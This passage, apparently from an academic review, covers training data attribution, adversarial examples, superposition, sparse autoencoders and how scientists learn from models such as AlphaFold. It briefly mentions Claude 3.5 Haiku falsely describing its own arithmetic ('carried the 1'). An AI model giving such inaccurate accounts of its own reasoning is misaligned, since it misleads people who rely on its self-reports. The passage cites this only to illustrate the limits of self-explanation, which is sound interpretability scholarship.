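Methods also disagree. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) applied 12 methods to 35 fine-tuned models. The methods used gradients, the model's activations and attention patterns, text similarity measured with other models, or shared words. Rankings based on gradients had almost no correlation with those based on text similarity. Methods that used different sources of information generally agreed poorly, and this varied little across models.

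Schoenegger and Roth then tried to use one method's scores to predict which of two documents another method would rank higher, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only between methods that used the same kind of information. Between methods that used different kinds, it exceeded 65% only when one used shared words and the other used text similarity. Schoenegger and Roth suggest that agreement on such pairs may explain why different methods often perform about equally well in practice.

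Even the higher figures may overstate how much the methods agree. The test fits a separate coefficient for each response, and the coefficient can be negative, so two methods that rank documents in exactly opposite orders would count as predicting each other perfectly. This could explain why ordinary gradient methods and one that uses the Hessian predicted each other well although their rankings barely correlated on average. Schoenegger and Roth did not retrain models without the top documents, so their results show that the methods measure different things but not which method comes closest to the counterfactual effect.

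### When another training run gives another answer

Søgaard objects that attributions of this kind are generally unreliable. An example changes a network's weights only to the extent that the network gets it wrong, and which examples it gets wrong depends on its current weights. Two networks with different starting weights will therefore learn from different examples, even if they see the same data in the same order. Changing only the order has a similar effect.

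There is fairly strong evidence that influence scores depend on a model's starting weights. In *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (2021), Karthikeyan and Søgaard scored every training example's influence on each of 200 test examples, then repeated this with different starting weights. All the methods they tried were extremely sensitive to the change. Leave-one-out retraining, which doesn't use the Hessian, was among the least stable, so poor Hessian approximations can't be the whole explanation.

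But an attribution can change between runs and still be correct. If two networks learned from different examples, a correct method should give different answers for them, just as correct descriptions of networks A and B must differ. To study one run, researchers can keep its random choices fixed and change only the data. Dai and colleagues did this with five models that differed only in their starting weights. They ranked the sentences by influence separately for each model, and removing the influential ones lowered accuracy in all five. Because the rankings were separate, this does not show that all five models learned from the same sentences.

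Mlodozeniec and colleagues address the problem by asking how leaving out an example would change the whole distribution of outputs over training runs. One can measure the change in the average output, the variance, or the overall shape of the distribution. In a simple curve-fitting task, leaving out the example with the largest effect on the distribution moved the average only modestly but made the outputs vary much more from run to run. A different example had the largest effect on the average. With images of handwritten digits, they predicted which examples would affect the variance and confirmed the predictions by retraining.

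Mlodozeniec and colleagues also explain why influence functions can work even when the loss has no unique minimum. Another method, unrolled differentiation, takes more computation because it follows every update in a training run to calculate how a small change in an example's weight would have changed the final model. They prove that, under certain assumptions, influence functions approximate the results of this method when training runs for long enough.

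But a distribution does not provide a single ranking of training examples. *f-INE* (2025) describes two harmful examples. Removing the first always raises accuracy by 0.1%, while removing the second raises it by 1% in one run out of ten and otherwise does nothing. The average effect is the same. Someone who will retrain once should probably remove the first, but someone who will train many models and keep the best should remove the second.

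The distribution is therefore the right thing to study when choosing data for a future model, since nobody yet knows the random choices its training will involve. It is less useful to a person who wants to know why an existing model rejected their loan application, because the examples that matter on average may have had little effect in the training run that produced that model.

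## Why learned features are hard to explain

Concept Influence can find the training examples that strengthen an internal feature, but only after someone has linked that feature to a concept such as "evil". Most of what training puts into a network comes without a label, and it is doubtful that people can always supply one. The reasons for doubt come from both philosophy of science and interpretability research. Put together, they form an argument with five premises:

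1. Networks succeed through features that nobody gave them.
2. Some of these features match no human concept.
3. Explanation methods report in a vocabulary that people fix beforehand, such as pixels or labelled concepts, so they show where a feature lies and not what it is.
4. Checking a proposed description of a feature requires independent knowledge of the feature, which researchers have in benchmark studies but lack when they are trying to discover something.
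5. Networks store features in overlapping form, and no single way of taking them apart is privileged.

One could conclude that people cannot explain what such networks learned, or, more weakly, that explaining it is hard and will sometimes fail.

### Features nobody supplied

An early AI program by Patrick Winston learned to describe arches from examples and counterexamples. Its programmers had supplied relations such as "left-of" and "supported by", so the program only had to combine them. *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem* (Boge, 2024) contrasts this program with an image generator that Bau and colleagues analyzed. They found hidden units whose activity matched the trees in the generated pictures. As they set more of these units to zero, the generator drew fewer trees. The generator had learned to make realistic pictures, and nobody had programmed in anything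 about trees.

One objection is that people supply more than the premise suggests. The collision data that Baldi and colleagues used included particle momenta, which, as Boge explains, physicists don't measure directly but calculate, using known laws, from the curve of a charged particle's track in a magnetic field. AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, likewise received information about the evolutionary history of proteins and the physical forces on molecules. So the contrast with Winston's program is partly a matter of degree.

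The premise holds despite this objection, because no one specified which of the generator's units should respond to trees. But the premise alone doesn't make learned features hard to explain. Bau and colleagues could explain what the units did because they already knew what a tree was.

### Proxies for concepts

Boge calls the tree units a functional concept proxy, a substructure of a network that plays the same causal role as a concept in some tasks but not all. If you ask someone to draw a forest, their concept of a tree helps cause the trees they draw, and the units play the same role in the generator. But a person can also use the concept to climb a tree or understand a sentence about one.

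Boge speaks of proxies mainly because of the generator's mistakes. Some of its units produced greyish-violet smudges in pictures, and Bau and colleagues improved the pictures by switching those units off. A person who learned what a bedroom is would be unlikely to learn that smudges belong in it. Boge concludes that the generator had probably learned which patterns of pixels occur together, without having a concept of the objects.

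The definition is deliberately broad. Boge accepts that an automatic door with an electric eye presumably has a proxy for "person", although its designers put it there. Having a proxy is therefore little evidence that a system is sophisticated. The term is useful because it allows for the possibility that something in a network functions like a concept no person has, whether or not networks have concepts of their own.

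### The Actually Smart Hans problem

Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to subtle cues from his trainer. AI researchers use his name for networks that succeed through features that don't generalise, such as copyright tags on horse pictures. Boge describes the opposite case, the Actually Smart Hans problem, in which a network succeeds through a feature that does generalise and could advance science, but people can't recognise the feature because they have no concept for it.

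Protein folding is a possible example. Boge quotes a staff member of Foldit, an online game about protein structures, who wrote in 2020 that AlphaFold had improved predictions of a protein's structure from its sequence but had not directly increased understanding of how the two are related.

Boge thinks that the problem would arise even if networks had real concepts, but that proxies make it worse, because a network with real concepts could perhaps teach them to us. Language models have become much better at conversation since Boge wrote, but Claude 3.5 Haiku's false claim that it carried the 1 shows that a fluent explanation may not describe the computation. A network trained only on collision data can't offer an explanation.

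In Boge's examples from physics, however, the networks found quantities that physicists already knew, such as mass. Boge relies largely on research into adversarial examples to show that networks also use features for which people have no concept.

### Learning from wrong labels

An adversarial example is an input with a small change that makes a network fail, although a person would still classify it correctly. In a well-known case, adding faint noise to an image of a panda made a classifier label it a gibbon, with more confidence than it had labelled the original a panda. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argued that classifiers fail in this way because they rely on real but fragile patterns in the data. Many researchers had regarded such failures as quirks of training or of inputs with many dimensions.

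They defined a feature as any function f of the input x, which makes it a data feature if it helps to predict the label. For two classes with labels y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

average of y · f(x) > 0

and robust if this average remains positive after an attacker makes the most damaging small change to each input. Suppose that a faint texture has the value 1 in every picture of a cat (y = 1) and −1 in every picture of a dog (y = −1). The average is 1, so the texture predicts the label perfectly. If an attacker can shift its value by 2 without anyone noticing, the average becomes −1 and the texture points to the wrong animal every time. It is a useful, non-robust feature.

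To show that classifiers use such features, Ilyas and colleagues slightly changed a picture of, say, a dog so that an ordinary classifier classified it as a cat. They then labelled it "cat", though to a person it still looked like a dog. They built a whole training set this way, trained a new classifier on it, and tested that classifier on normal, correctly labelled pictures.

| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on part of ImageNet |
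|---|---|---|
| Normal pictures | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, new labels chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, same wrong label for each class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 consists of small pictures in ten classes, so guessing would be right 10% of the time. The result in the last row is the most striking, because a classifier that learns from what people can see would call normal dogs cats if all the dogs in its training data had the label "cat". The new classifier was still right far more often than chance, so the small changes must have carried information that also helps with normal pictures. Ilyas and colleagues concluded that as long as models rely on such features, no explanation can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model.

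Later work has made this conclusion less secure. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction (2020)* suggests that people may be unable to see the features because they are too fine for human vision or too spread out over the image, and asks whether people would use them if they could recognise them. Being unable to see a feature doesn't mean we can't have a concept of it, since we have a concept of X-rays, which are invisible.

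The fragile, or non-robust, features may also be related to familiar ones. In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird (2021)*, a classifier trained on data in which only non-robust features were useful scored well above chance on test pictures in which only robust features were useful. The paper concludes that the robust and non-robust features networks learn are closely connected, and that non-robust features may be more interpretable than they look.

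Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, tested whether robust and non-robust features were useful for more than predicting labels. They made one version of CIFAR-10 with only robust features and another with only non-robust ones. They trained networks on each version in four ways, three of which used no labels. One of these three, for example, trained networks to fill in hidden parts of a picture. They divided each network's accuracy by the accuracy it reached when trained on normal pictures. In the worst of the four cases, the result was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. Li and colleagues call the non-robust features shortcuts that depend on the training method. These are still data features, since they predict the labels, but a scientist has less reason to expect them to reveal anything important about cats or dogs.

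Some adversarial examples involve no data feature. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal (2026)* describes "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one set of weights. Ilyas and colleagues had allowed for this possibility in 2019.

There is therefore good evidence that networks use features people can't see, but much weaker evidence that they use features people could find no concept for. An explanation based on overlapping features, discussed below, further weakens the evidence for the second claim.

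### Pixels, labels and sentences

Suppose a classifier accepts a picture of a red sports car, and a heatmap highlights the car. As Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023) point out in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, the heatmap does not show whether the classifier responded to a car, to something red or to something sporty. These possibilities lead to different predictions about a blue sports car.

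Methods that use labelled concepts are more specific. Bau and colleagues' network dissection, which Boge describes, starts with pictures in which people have labelled every pixel. For each unit in a network, it marks the areas where the unit is unusually active and compares them with the areas that have each label. The score is the number of pixels in both areas divided by the number in either. If a unit is unusually active over 100 pixels, the label "dog" covers 150 and the two areas share 75, the score is 75/175, or about 0.43. The unit gets the label with the highest score, so a feature that has no label of its own can at best get the name of something similar.

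A label that fits can also be incomplete. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (La Rosa, 2024) shows a neuron that responded to windmills, closets and amusement parks at different levels of activation. Someone who looked only at its strongest activations would have missed some of these.

The premise is right about heatmaps and lists of labels. But sparse autoencoders don't need a list, so they can find a feature that nobody has thought of. Researchers can then measure when the feature is active and what happens when they switch it off, without naming it.

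A defender of the premise could answer that people still need the vocabulary to say what a feature is. Researchers usually read the texts or look at the pictures that activate it most and describe what these have in common. A natural language autoencoder also produces its descriptions in ordinary words.

But ordinary words can describe far more than a list of labels can. No single word means "the sum of a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9", yet this phrase describes one of Claude 3.5 Haiku's features well enough to predict its effects in a journal citation. A feature's lack of a name is a problem only if no reasonably short description fits it. The premise therefore doesn't hold for all methods, though writing a good description remains hard.

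How good a description is also depends on the reader. Marconato and colleagues give the example of "intraepithelial", which may be essential in an explanation for a doctor but meaningless to a patient. A claim that a feature matches no human concept therefore needs to hold for specialists too. The people who label image datasets are a poor guide to what specialists know.

### New words for machine concepts

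If existing words do not fit, people could invent new ones. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose new words for human concepts that machines should learn and for machine concepts that people should learn. A good new word would be general enough to use in many contexts but specific enough to convey precise information.

As a proof of concept, Hewitt and colleagues introduced one word that controlled the length of a language model's responses and another that made them more varied. These examples show that new words can help control a model. They are weaker evidence that people can learn a machine's concepts, because length and variety are already familiar. Research on chess concepts from the program AlphaZero tests more directly whether people can learn such concepts.

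Naming a feature also does little to explain it. Anyone can call entry 4,017 in a dictionary of learned features "blick", but they will understand it only when they can recognise new cases and say what follows from them. Boge notes that physicists arrived at concepts such as spin and entanglement through a long exchange between evidence and theory. Still, students now learn these concepts, which once had no match in anyone's vocabulary.

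### Finding a description and checking it

Iten and colleagues trained a network called SciNet to predict a pendulum's position from its earlier positions. The network had to pass everything it learned about each pendulum through three units. When the researchers compared these units with the constants in the textbook equation, they found that one varied with the damping constant, another varied with the spring constant, and the third was barely active. SciNet seems to have rediscovered the quantities that physicists use, but Boge observes that this was easy to see only because the researchers already knew what to plot the units against.

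In many of interpretability's successes, researchers already knew what to look for. Data planing removes a variable that someone has named in advance, and the tests on fine-tuned models compare a description with a known purpose. Boge is right that such cases do not show how well the methods would work on something new.

SciNet illustrates a problem with finding a description, but the premise is about checking one. People can check a description without knowing the right answer if it makes predictions that could fail. Lindsey and colleagues had no answer key for the last-digit feature, but they correctly predicted how replacing it would change a publication year. Shi and colleagues rank claims about features by strength, and their highest level requires an account to predict the results of changes it was not fitted to. Researchers can meet this requirement without independent knowledge of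 the feature.

Researchers in a new field lack a list of good candidate features. Baldi and colleagues trained networks on 21 low-level inputs, which make 210 pairs, and the two numbers in each pair can be combined in many ways. Someone who didn't know the theory of relativity would have been unlikely to try the combination that gives a mass.

Several descriptions may also pass every available test, as Méloux and colleagues found for their tiny networks. Testing more predictions can rule out some, though possibly not all. So the premise is false as stated, but a weaker version is plausible. Success rates on benchmarks probably overstate how often a method would succeed at discovery, because somebody had already thought of every correct answer in a benchmark.

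### Three features in two dimensions

Superposition means that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. The directions of the features then have to overlap, because a space has room for only as many directions at right angles as it has dimensions. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of ResNet-18, an image classifier that distinguishes 1,000 classes using activations with only 512 dimensions, so the directions for the classes can't all be at right angles.

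An example from Shi and colleagues shows how this can work. Three features share two dimensions, and their directions are 120° apart:

- feature 1: (1, 0)
- feature 2: (−0.5, 0.87)
- feature 3: (−0.5, −0.87)

The activation is the sum of the directions of all features present. To read a feature back, we multiply the activation by the feature's direction, number by number, add the results, and replace a negative total with zero.

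| Features present | Activation | Totals for features 1, 2 and 3 | After replacing negative totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is present, the reading is perfect. When two are present, it shows the right features but at half strength. When all three are present, the activation is the same as when none are, so no method could tell these two cases apart. These errors matter little if the features are rare. If each is present in 1% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more occur together in only about 3 of every 10,000 inputs.

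Superposition would explain why one neuron often responds to several unrelated things, but a neuron can also do this without superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that if two features have directions at right angles, each aligned with its own neuron, rotating both directions by 45° makes each neuron respond to both features. The directions stay at right angles, and rotating them back gives each feature its own neuron again.

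Even when features overlap, some ways of separating the activations into features are better than others. The three directions above are the right ones because we used them to build the activations, but someone who has only the activations may be unable to recover them. For example, the activation (0.5, 0.87) has a length of 1, so it could come from features 1 and 2 together or from a single fourth feature. If feature 1 is "red" and feature 2 is "car", the fourth would be "red car". Sparse autoencoders favour descriptions with few active entries, so if red cars are common, one may learn an entry for them even though the network combined two separate features.

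### Another look at the wrong labels

Overlap provides a different explanation of adversarial examples. In the three-feature case, lowering both feature 2 and feature 3 by 0.1 changes the activation exactly as raising feature 1 by 0.1 would. A real network has many more features. If 400 of them each overlap with "cat" by 0.05, raising each one by 0.05 adds 400 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 1 to the reading for "cat", as much as a real cat might. The combined change would look like noise because the 400 features have nothing in common except their overlap with "cat".

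In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) use this idea to reinterpret the experiment with wrong labels. On their account, the altered pictures activated a mixture of ordinary, useful features that interfere with one another. A new classifier could learn from this mixture and then do well on normal pictures, even if none of the features were alien to people.

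This explanation works only if the new classifier's features overlap in much the same way as the old one's. Stevinson and colleagues found some support for this in small artificial networks. As different networks arranged their features more similarly, the share of attacks that worked on a second network rose from 5% to 98%. The attacks also closely matched those they had calculated from the overlaps.

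The evidence from ordinary networks is less direct. Gorton and Lewis could vary the amount of overlap in toy models with 100 features and 20 hidden units, and more overlap generally made the models easier to attack. They couldn't do this in ResNet-18, so they compared versions that had received different amounts of training against attacks. Sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more resistant versions better, which would be expected if those versions had less overlap but doesn't measure overlap itself. Stevinson and colleagues consider superposition sufficient but not necessary for such attacks, and think it adds to the explanation based on the data rather than replacing it.

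So both explanations may be partly right. But if familiar features in an unfamiliar mixture can produce the 2019 result, that result is no longer strong evidence that networks use features beyond human concepts.

### Different seeds, different dictionaries

Sparse autoencoders can learn different features from the same network when only the random seed changes. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders with dictionaries of about 131,000 entries on part of the language model Llama 3 8B, changing only the seed. Only 30% of the entries were shared between seeds. If the autoencoders had found the features that the network really uses, the dictionaries should have been the same.

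Paulo and Belrose found similar disagreement in several layers of three language models. An older type of autoencoder, which penalises the total strength of active entries, gave more stable results than the newer TopK type, which keeps only a fixed number of the strongest entries. They conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activations, but that researchers should not treat it as a complete list of the features a model uses.

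A more recent study, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026), suggests this problem is less serious. It estimated how likely each entry was to have a similar counterpart in another training run. The stable entries contributed most to reconstructing the activations and preserving the model's predictions. The unstable ones each had little effect and responded mostly to rare, superficial patterns in the text. The 30% figure counts all entries equally, so it exaggerates the important differences between dictionaries.

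Gerasimov and colleagues also argue that the unstable entries are more than noise. In an artificial case where they knew the true features, different runs found the same small subspace but divided it up differently. Each division could describe any point in the subspace, so it would be pointless to ask which one was already there. In such cases, researchers may be able to explain what the subspace as a whole contributes, even though its individual entries have no fixed meaning.

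An entry that is stable across seeds can still be wrong. If sparse autoencoders have a consistent bias toward a single entry for "red car" over separate entries for "red" and "car", they will learn "red car" with every seed.

### Dictionaries for random networks

A further test of a dictionary is whether it shows anything the network learned in training. The title of *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers (2025)* states a worrying result about the usual automated scores, which measure how well a description in words predicts when an entry is active. Even a network that has learned nothing can get high scores, presumably because random weights still pass on information about the input. For example, an entry that responds to the word "Tuesday" has a simple and accurate description whether or not the network has been trained.

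Another test uses a trained network but restricts the training of the dictionary. Shi and colleagues report that sparse autoencoders whose directions could barely move from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders (2026)* discusses this comparison with random baselines.

Both results cast more doubt on the scores than on every use of the dictionaries. A high score shows that a description fits an entry, but not that the network learned the feature or uses it. Researchers can test whether the network learned the feature by comparing it with a random network, and whether it uses the feature by changing activations. For example, Lindsey and colleagues' swap between Texas and California features would have been very unlikely to work if those features were arbitrary. But few entries in any large dictionary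 have been tested this specifically.

There is therefore good evidence that networks store features in overlapping form, and in some places this is certain. The further claim that no way of separating these features is privileged is doubtful for the stable entries but plausible for many others.

### Impossible or only difficult?

Even if all five premises were true, explanation would still be possible, because people can acquire new concepts. Boge mentions the Rydberg formula, which described the spacing of lines in the light from atoms before anyone knew what caused it. More than two decades later, Niels Bohr used it to develop a model of the atom, with concepts that Rydberg did not have. Boge therefore calls the Actually Smart Hans problem contingent, meaning that nothing about deep networks makes it inevitable.

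Ilyas and colleagues come closer to claiming that explanation is impossible, but only for models that rely on non-robust features. As a remedy, they propose building human preferences about features into training. Training against attacks tends to make networks easier to interpret, though often less accurate. It also produces a different network, so explaining the new one clearly would not show what the original had learned. A scientist might care most about what the new training removed.

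The number of features is a more practical obstacle. Boge expects interpretability methods to help in some cases but doubts they will be enough when a network's success depends on many new and complex concepts at once. A person who spent one minute on each of 131,000 dictionary entries would need about 270 eight-hour days. Language models can read the entries much faster, but speed does not help with entries whose meaning changes from one dictionary to the next.

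The obstacles also make each other worse. Someone has to think of a description before it can be tested, which is harder if the feature is unlike anything familiar, and harder still if each attempt to isolate the feature gives a different result. Features for trees, Texas or the last digit of a sum mostly avoid these problems. The argument is strong only for features that are both new to people and difficult to isolate, and nobody knows what share of a large network's features are like this.

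If explaining what a network learned is truly impossible, the most likely reason is that the network works by combining a vast number of weak regularities that have no shorter summary. The individual features need not be strange. People could understand every part but not the whole, as with Søgaard's naive Bayes classifier.

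## Turning learned features into scientific knowledge

A scientist who uses a network to predict diseases or protein structures usually wants to learn about diseases or proteins, not about the network. Sullivan (2022), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, argues that the main obstacle to this is link uncertainty, not the network's opacity. Link uncertainty is a lack of evidence connecting the model to the part of the world it is meant to capture.

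### Evidence that connects a model to the world

Sullivan begins with Thomas Schelling's 1971 model, in which two kinds of coin are placed on a checkerboard. A coin moves to the nearest empty square if more than 70% of its neighbours are of the other kind. After enough moves, the two kinds occupy separate areas. This shows how a city could become segregated through individual preferences alone, without institutional racism. But only evidence about why people actually move, not a closer look at how each coin moved, could show that this happened in any real city. Researchers did not test this explanation until many years later.

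Sullivan then compares three neural networks that are about equally opaque. One classifies pictures of moles as cancerous or healthy. Doctors already know much about how a mole's appearance relates to cancer, so they can use the network to explain to a patient why a biopsy makes sense. Another network, Deep Patient, learned from the records of about 700,000 patients to predict 78 medical problems, including schizophrenia. It had trouble predicting uncomplicated diabetes, and its developers suspected the reason was that doctors often screen for diabetes at routine check-ups. If so, the network was partly tracking doctors' decisions to order tests.

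The last of the three networks guessed sexual orientation from photographs on dating websites. With five pictures of each person, it could tell which of two men was gay 91% of the time, and which of two women 83% of the time. Its developers took this as support for a theory that hormones before birth affect both sexual orientation and facial features. But the network also used grooming and the conventions of profile pictures, which have nothing to do with those hormones. Sullivan concludes that the mole network helps us understand the most and the dating network the least, and attributes the difference to the evidence linking each network to the world.

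The philosophers Räz and Beisbart replied that these examples show that links matter, but don't show that opacity is unimportant. Sullivan had compared the hidden details of a network to those of a program that calculates factorials, such as 4! = 24. A climate scientist can use that program without knowing how it does the multiplication because the scientist knows exactly which function it computes. But nobody has a comparably short description of what an image classifier computes, and nobody can list all its outputs, since even at 28 by 28 pixels there are about 10²³⁶ possible black-and-white pictures.

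As Boge and Mosig explain, Räz and Beisbart allow that a network can give scientists objectual understanding, which is a grasp of a subject as a whole. For example, biologists can learn a great deal about protein structures from AlphaFold2's predictions, but the predictions don't explain why a protein folds the way it does.

In *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, Beisbart says this kind of understanding requires an explanation that is at least roughly correct, good reason to accept it, and the ability to draw inferences from it. A network that correctly forecasts a thunderstorm could meet these conditions only if it contained an explanation of the storm, and scientists typically don't know whether it does. Beisbart doesn't deny that they can extract useful information by investigating the network further.

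The two loan networks show why evidence about the world is not enough. Suppose economists established that people's past repayments affect whether they repay again, but their addresses do not. This would link network B to the world, because it uses only the repayment record, but it would count against network A, which also uses the address. A bank that didn't know which network it had could not tell whether the evidence supported its network. Link uncertainty therefore includes some of what Boge calls what-opacity. Sullivan partly accepts this, since the problems in the diabetes and grooming cases both concern which features the networks used, and Sullivan relies on heatmaps to rule out unsuitable ones. The disagreement is mostly about whether such rough checks are enough. Heatmaps often fail simple tests, so Räz and Beisbart seem to have the stronger case.

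### Explaining the model and explaining its success

Boge and Mosig take a position between the two. They agree with Räz and Beisbart that scientists have to know which features a network learned, but deny that this requires knowing how the network works in general.

Explainable AI in the narrow sense covers methods that explain only the workings of a model. The broad sense also covers methods, such as data planing, that point to what in the world makes the model successful. A scientist combines the output of such a method, perhaps a heatmap or a list of important variables, with existing knowledge to form a hypothesis about the world. The scientist has to understand this hypothesis, but the network can remain largely opaque.

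In *Understanding (and) Machine Learning's Black Box Explanation Problems*, Boge describes three ways scientists can use a successful model to understand the world. They can work out how the model arrives at its predictions and adopt its method. They can find out which variables it relies on and build a separate, explanatory model that makes the same predictions. Or they can learn directly from the predictions, as Sullivan suggests, though Boge thinks this gives much weaker understanding. Physicists have begun to develop tools for building a separate model, including ones that turn what a network learned into a formula, but they have tried these tools on data they already understood.

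A hypothesis drawn from a heatmap may be only a plausible story, so Boge and Mosig demand that it be testable. They use the history of scurvy to show the value of a tested explanation. In the 18th century, the naval surgeon James Lind showed that lemons cured the disease, and the British navy introduced a daily ration in 1797. For more than a century, the remedy sometimes failed, and only the discovery of vitamin C explained why. Boiling the juice, storing it in copper, or replacing Mediterranean lemons with West Indian limes had made it much less effective. The discovery also led to cheap synthetic vitamin C. Similarly, a scientist who has only a list of important variables may know that something works without knowing when it will fail.

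To say what makes a good test, Boge and Mosig borrow a measure of explanatory power from Schupbach and Sprenger. For a hypothesis H and a possible piece of new evidence E, it is

[P(H | E) − P(H | not E)] / [P(H | E) + P(H | not E)]

P(H | E) is how probable H would be if we found the evidence E, given everything we already know. The measure runs from 1, if H explains the evidence perfectly, to −1, if H would perfectly explain its absence. If H would be 90% probable given E and 10% probable given its absence, the explanatory power of H is 0.8. A rival hypothesis with these probabilities reversed has an explanatory power of −0.8, so looking for E is a good way to choose between the two. Finding E would not help us choose if both hypotheses led us to expect it equally.

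A study of tumours by Schuhmacher and colleagues shows that a hypothesis can pass a good test and still concern only the model. Their network classified images of tissue, and a map of its activations highlighted regions that might have been cancerous or might just have contained bright pixels. The researchers located the tumours independently with a standard stain, and the results agreed with the map. This is good evidence that the network had learned to find tumours, but it revealed nothing new about cancer.

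### Caffeine and molecules with two targets

Boge and Mosig's best example of learning about the world from a model comes from pharmacology. Some drug-like molecules act on two targets in the body, such as an enzyme and a receptor, and chemists want to know which parts of a molecule are responsible. Feldmann and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish these dual-target molecules from single-target ones. An earlier study had found that a classifier trained on one pair of targets usually did no better than guessing on another pair. So if structure determines dual-target activity at all, the relevant structures seem to differ between pairs.

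The researchers calculated Shapley values to find the structural features that mattered most for each classification as "dual-target". They then took the features that came up most often and marked them on diagrams of the molecules. In several cases, the marked atoms formed a connected piece that a chemist would recognise. For one pair of targets, this piece was caffeine. The classifiers also misclassified almost all of the few single-target molecules that contained caffeine, as one would expect if they treated caffeine as a sign that a molecule was dual-target.

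This suggested a hypothesis about chemistry, that caffeine causes certain molecules to act on both targets. Feldmann and colleagues searched the literature and found a 2008 study of a clearly different group of molecules containing caffeine that acted on both the enzyme monoamine oxidase B and the adenosine A2A receptor.

Boge and Mosig conclude that the only reasonable explanation left was that acting on both targets is connected to caffeine. A connection seems likely, but some single-target molecules also contain caffeine, which suggests that caffeine is not sufficient by itself, unless nobody had properly tested those molecules on the second target. Searching for published support is also a weaker test than a new experiment, because it is easy to find studies that agree. They propose a better test, which would compare a large and varied group of molecules with caffeine to a similar group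 without it.

The case also provides little evidence about features that deep networks learn on their own, because the classifiers were random forests, which combine many decision trees, and people had supplied the structural features. The chemical literature already described caffeine and its effect on the two targets. Still, the case shows how an explanation method can lead to a claim about the world that an experiment could refute.

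*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) distinguishes three things: the real relationship in nature, f; the function a model learned, h\*; and the simpler function that an explanation method fits to the model, p\*. Critics of such methods usually ask whether p\* matches h\*, and Oh cites a proof that popular attribution methods can predict a model's behavior no better than guessing. But Oh thinks scientists should care more about whether p\* leads to claims about f that survive testing.

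This is reasonable for a chemist who wants to design a drug. If the Shapley values had wrongly highlighted caffeine, a successful experiment with caffeine would still be a discovery, but it would not be evidence about what the classifier had learned. A claim about the model and a claim about the world need separate tests, even if they came from the same heatmap.

### What AlphaFold learned about proteins

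A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. *Improved protein structure prediction using potentials from deep learning* (Senior, Evans and colleagues, 2020) describes the first AlphaFold program. Its network predicted the distances between pairs of amino acids in the folded protein, and the researchers used an attribution method called integrated gradients to find out which inputs mattered.

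Integrated gradients compares the actual input x with a baseline input b, such as all zeros. It moves in a straight line from b to x and averages the slope of the output F with respect to each input along the way:

attribution of input i = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × average of ∂F/∂xᵢ between b and x

Suppose a network multiplies its two inputs, and both are 1. The slope with respect to the first input equals the value of the second, which rises steadily from 0 to 1 along the line from the baseline (0, 0) to (1, 1). The slope averages 0.5, so the first input gets an attribution of 0.5. The second gets the same by symmetry, and the two attributions add up to the output of 1.

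When two amino acids were in direct contact, the most influential inputs concerned pairs within or between the local structures, such as helices, that contained them. Senior and colleagues concluded that the network used intermediate predictions to discover important interactions and drew on information from related parts of the chain. Biologists had known about these local structures for decades, and could compare the attributions with protein structures that laboratories had already determined. This makes it plausible that the network learned something real about proteins. But the result concerns the network's predictions, so it doesn't show that a protein forms these structures first and then uses them to fold the rest.

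AlphaFold2 followed in 2020 and was far more accurate. According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), scientists understand parts of how it operates but have no complete mechanistic explanation of why it works so well. Even such an explanation might not show why proteins fold as they do. Boge and Mosig quote the science writer Philip Ball, who objected that AlphaFold evades the problem of folding by finding correlations between sequences and known structures.

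Boge and Mosig are a little more hopeful, because Roney and Ovchinnikov found evidence that AlphaFold2 learned at least part of the physics that determines which shapes are possible. If its activations carry that information, people skilled at reading them might be able to rule out some theories of folding. Guo and colleagues have already learned something from its outputs by treating its confidence in each part of a structure as a measure of how flexible that part is. They compared this measure with computer simulations of how proteins move, and the results suggested that AlphaFold2 captures some of this motion as well as shape. But they relied on the simulations both to check the measure and to explain why some parts move more than others.

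### Features inside protein and genome models

More recent work examines activations directly. *Two Stages of Folding* (2026) compares ESMFold, OpenFold and Boltz-1, three networks that predict protein structures. In ESMFold, 48 successive blocks refine one description of the individual amino acids and another of every pair. In the second of the two stages the paper identifies, the pair description becomes an approximate map of distances. When the researchers changed this map, the predicted protein formed new contacts and hairpin-like shapes, so the network uses the distances as well as encoding them.

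Distance was not a new concept, but it was worth finding out that the networks organise their calculations around it. All three networks had a similar internal organisation despite differences in their design and training. This organisation may not reflect how real proteins fold, because the blocks are successive steps in a calculation and need not correspond to the shapes a protein passes through over time. A network could reach the right final structure through steps that no protein takes, and several networks could share those steps because they all have the same task.

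*Structure, Not Sequence* (2026) used sparse autoencoders to look for less familiar features in the part of ESMFold that works out the geometry. A language model described the autoencoders' dictionary entries, and the researchers traced how the entries combine from block to block. The entries' activity predicted the quality of ESMFold's structures. The researchers also followed the entries through to the predicted structures and compared the computation with known biochemistry to find where the two agreed and where they differed.

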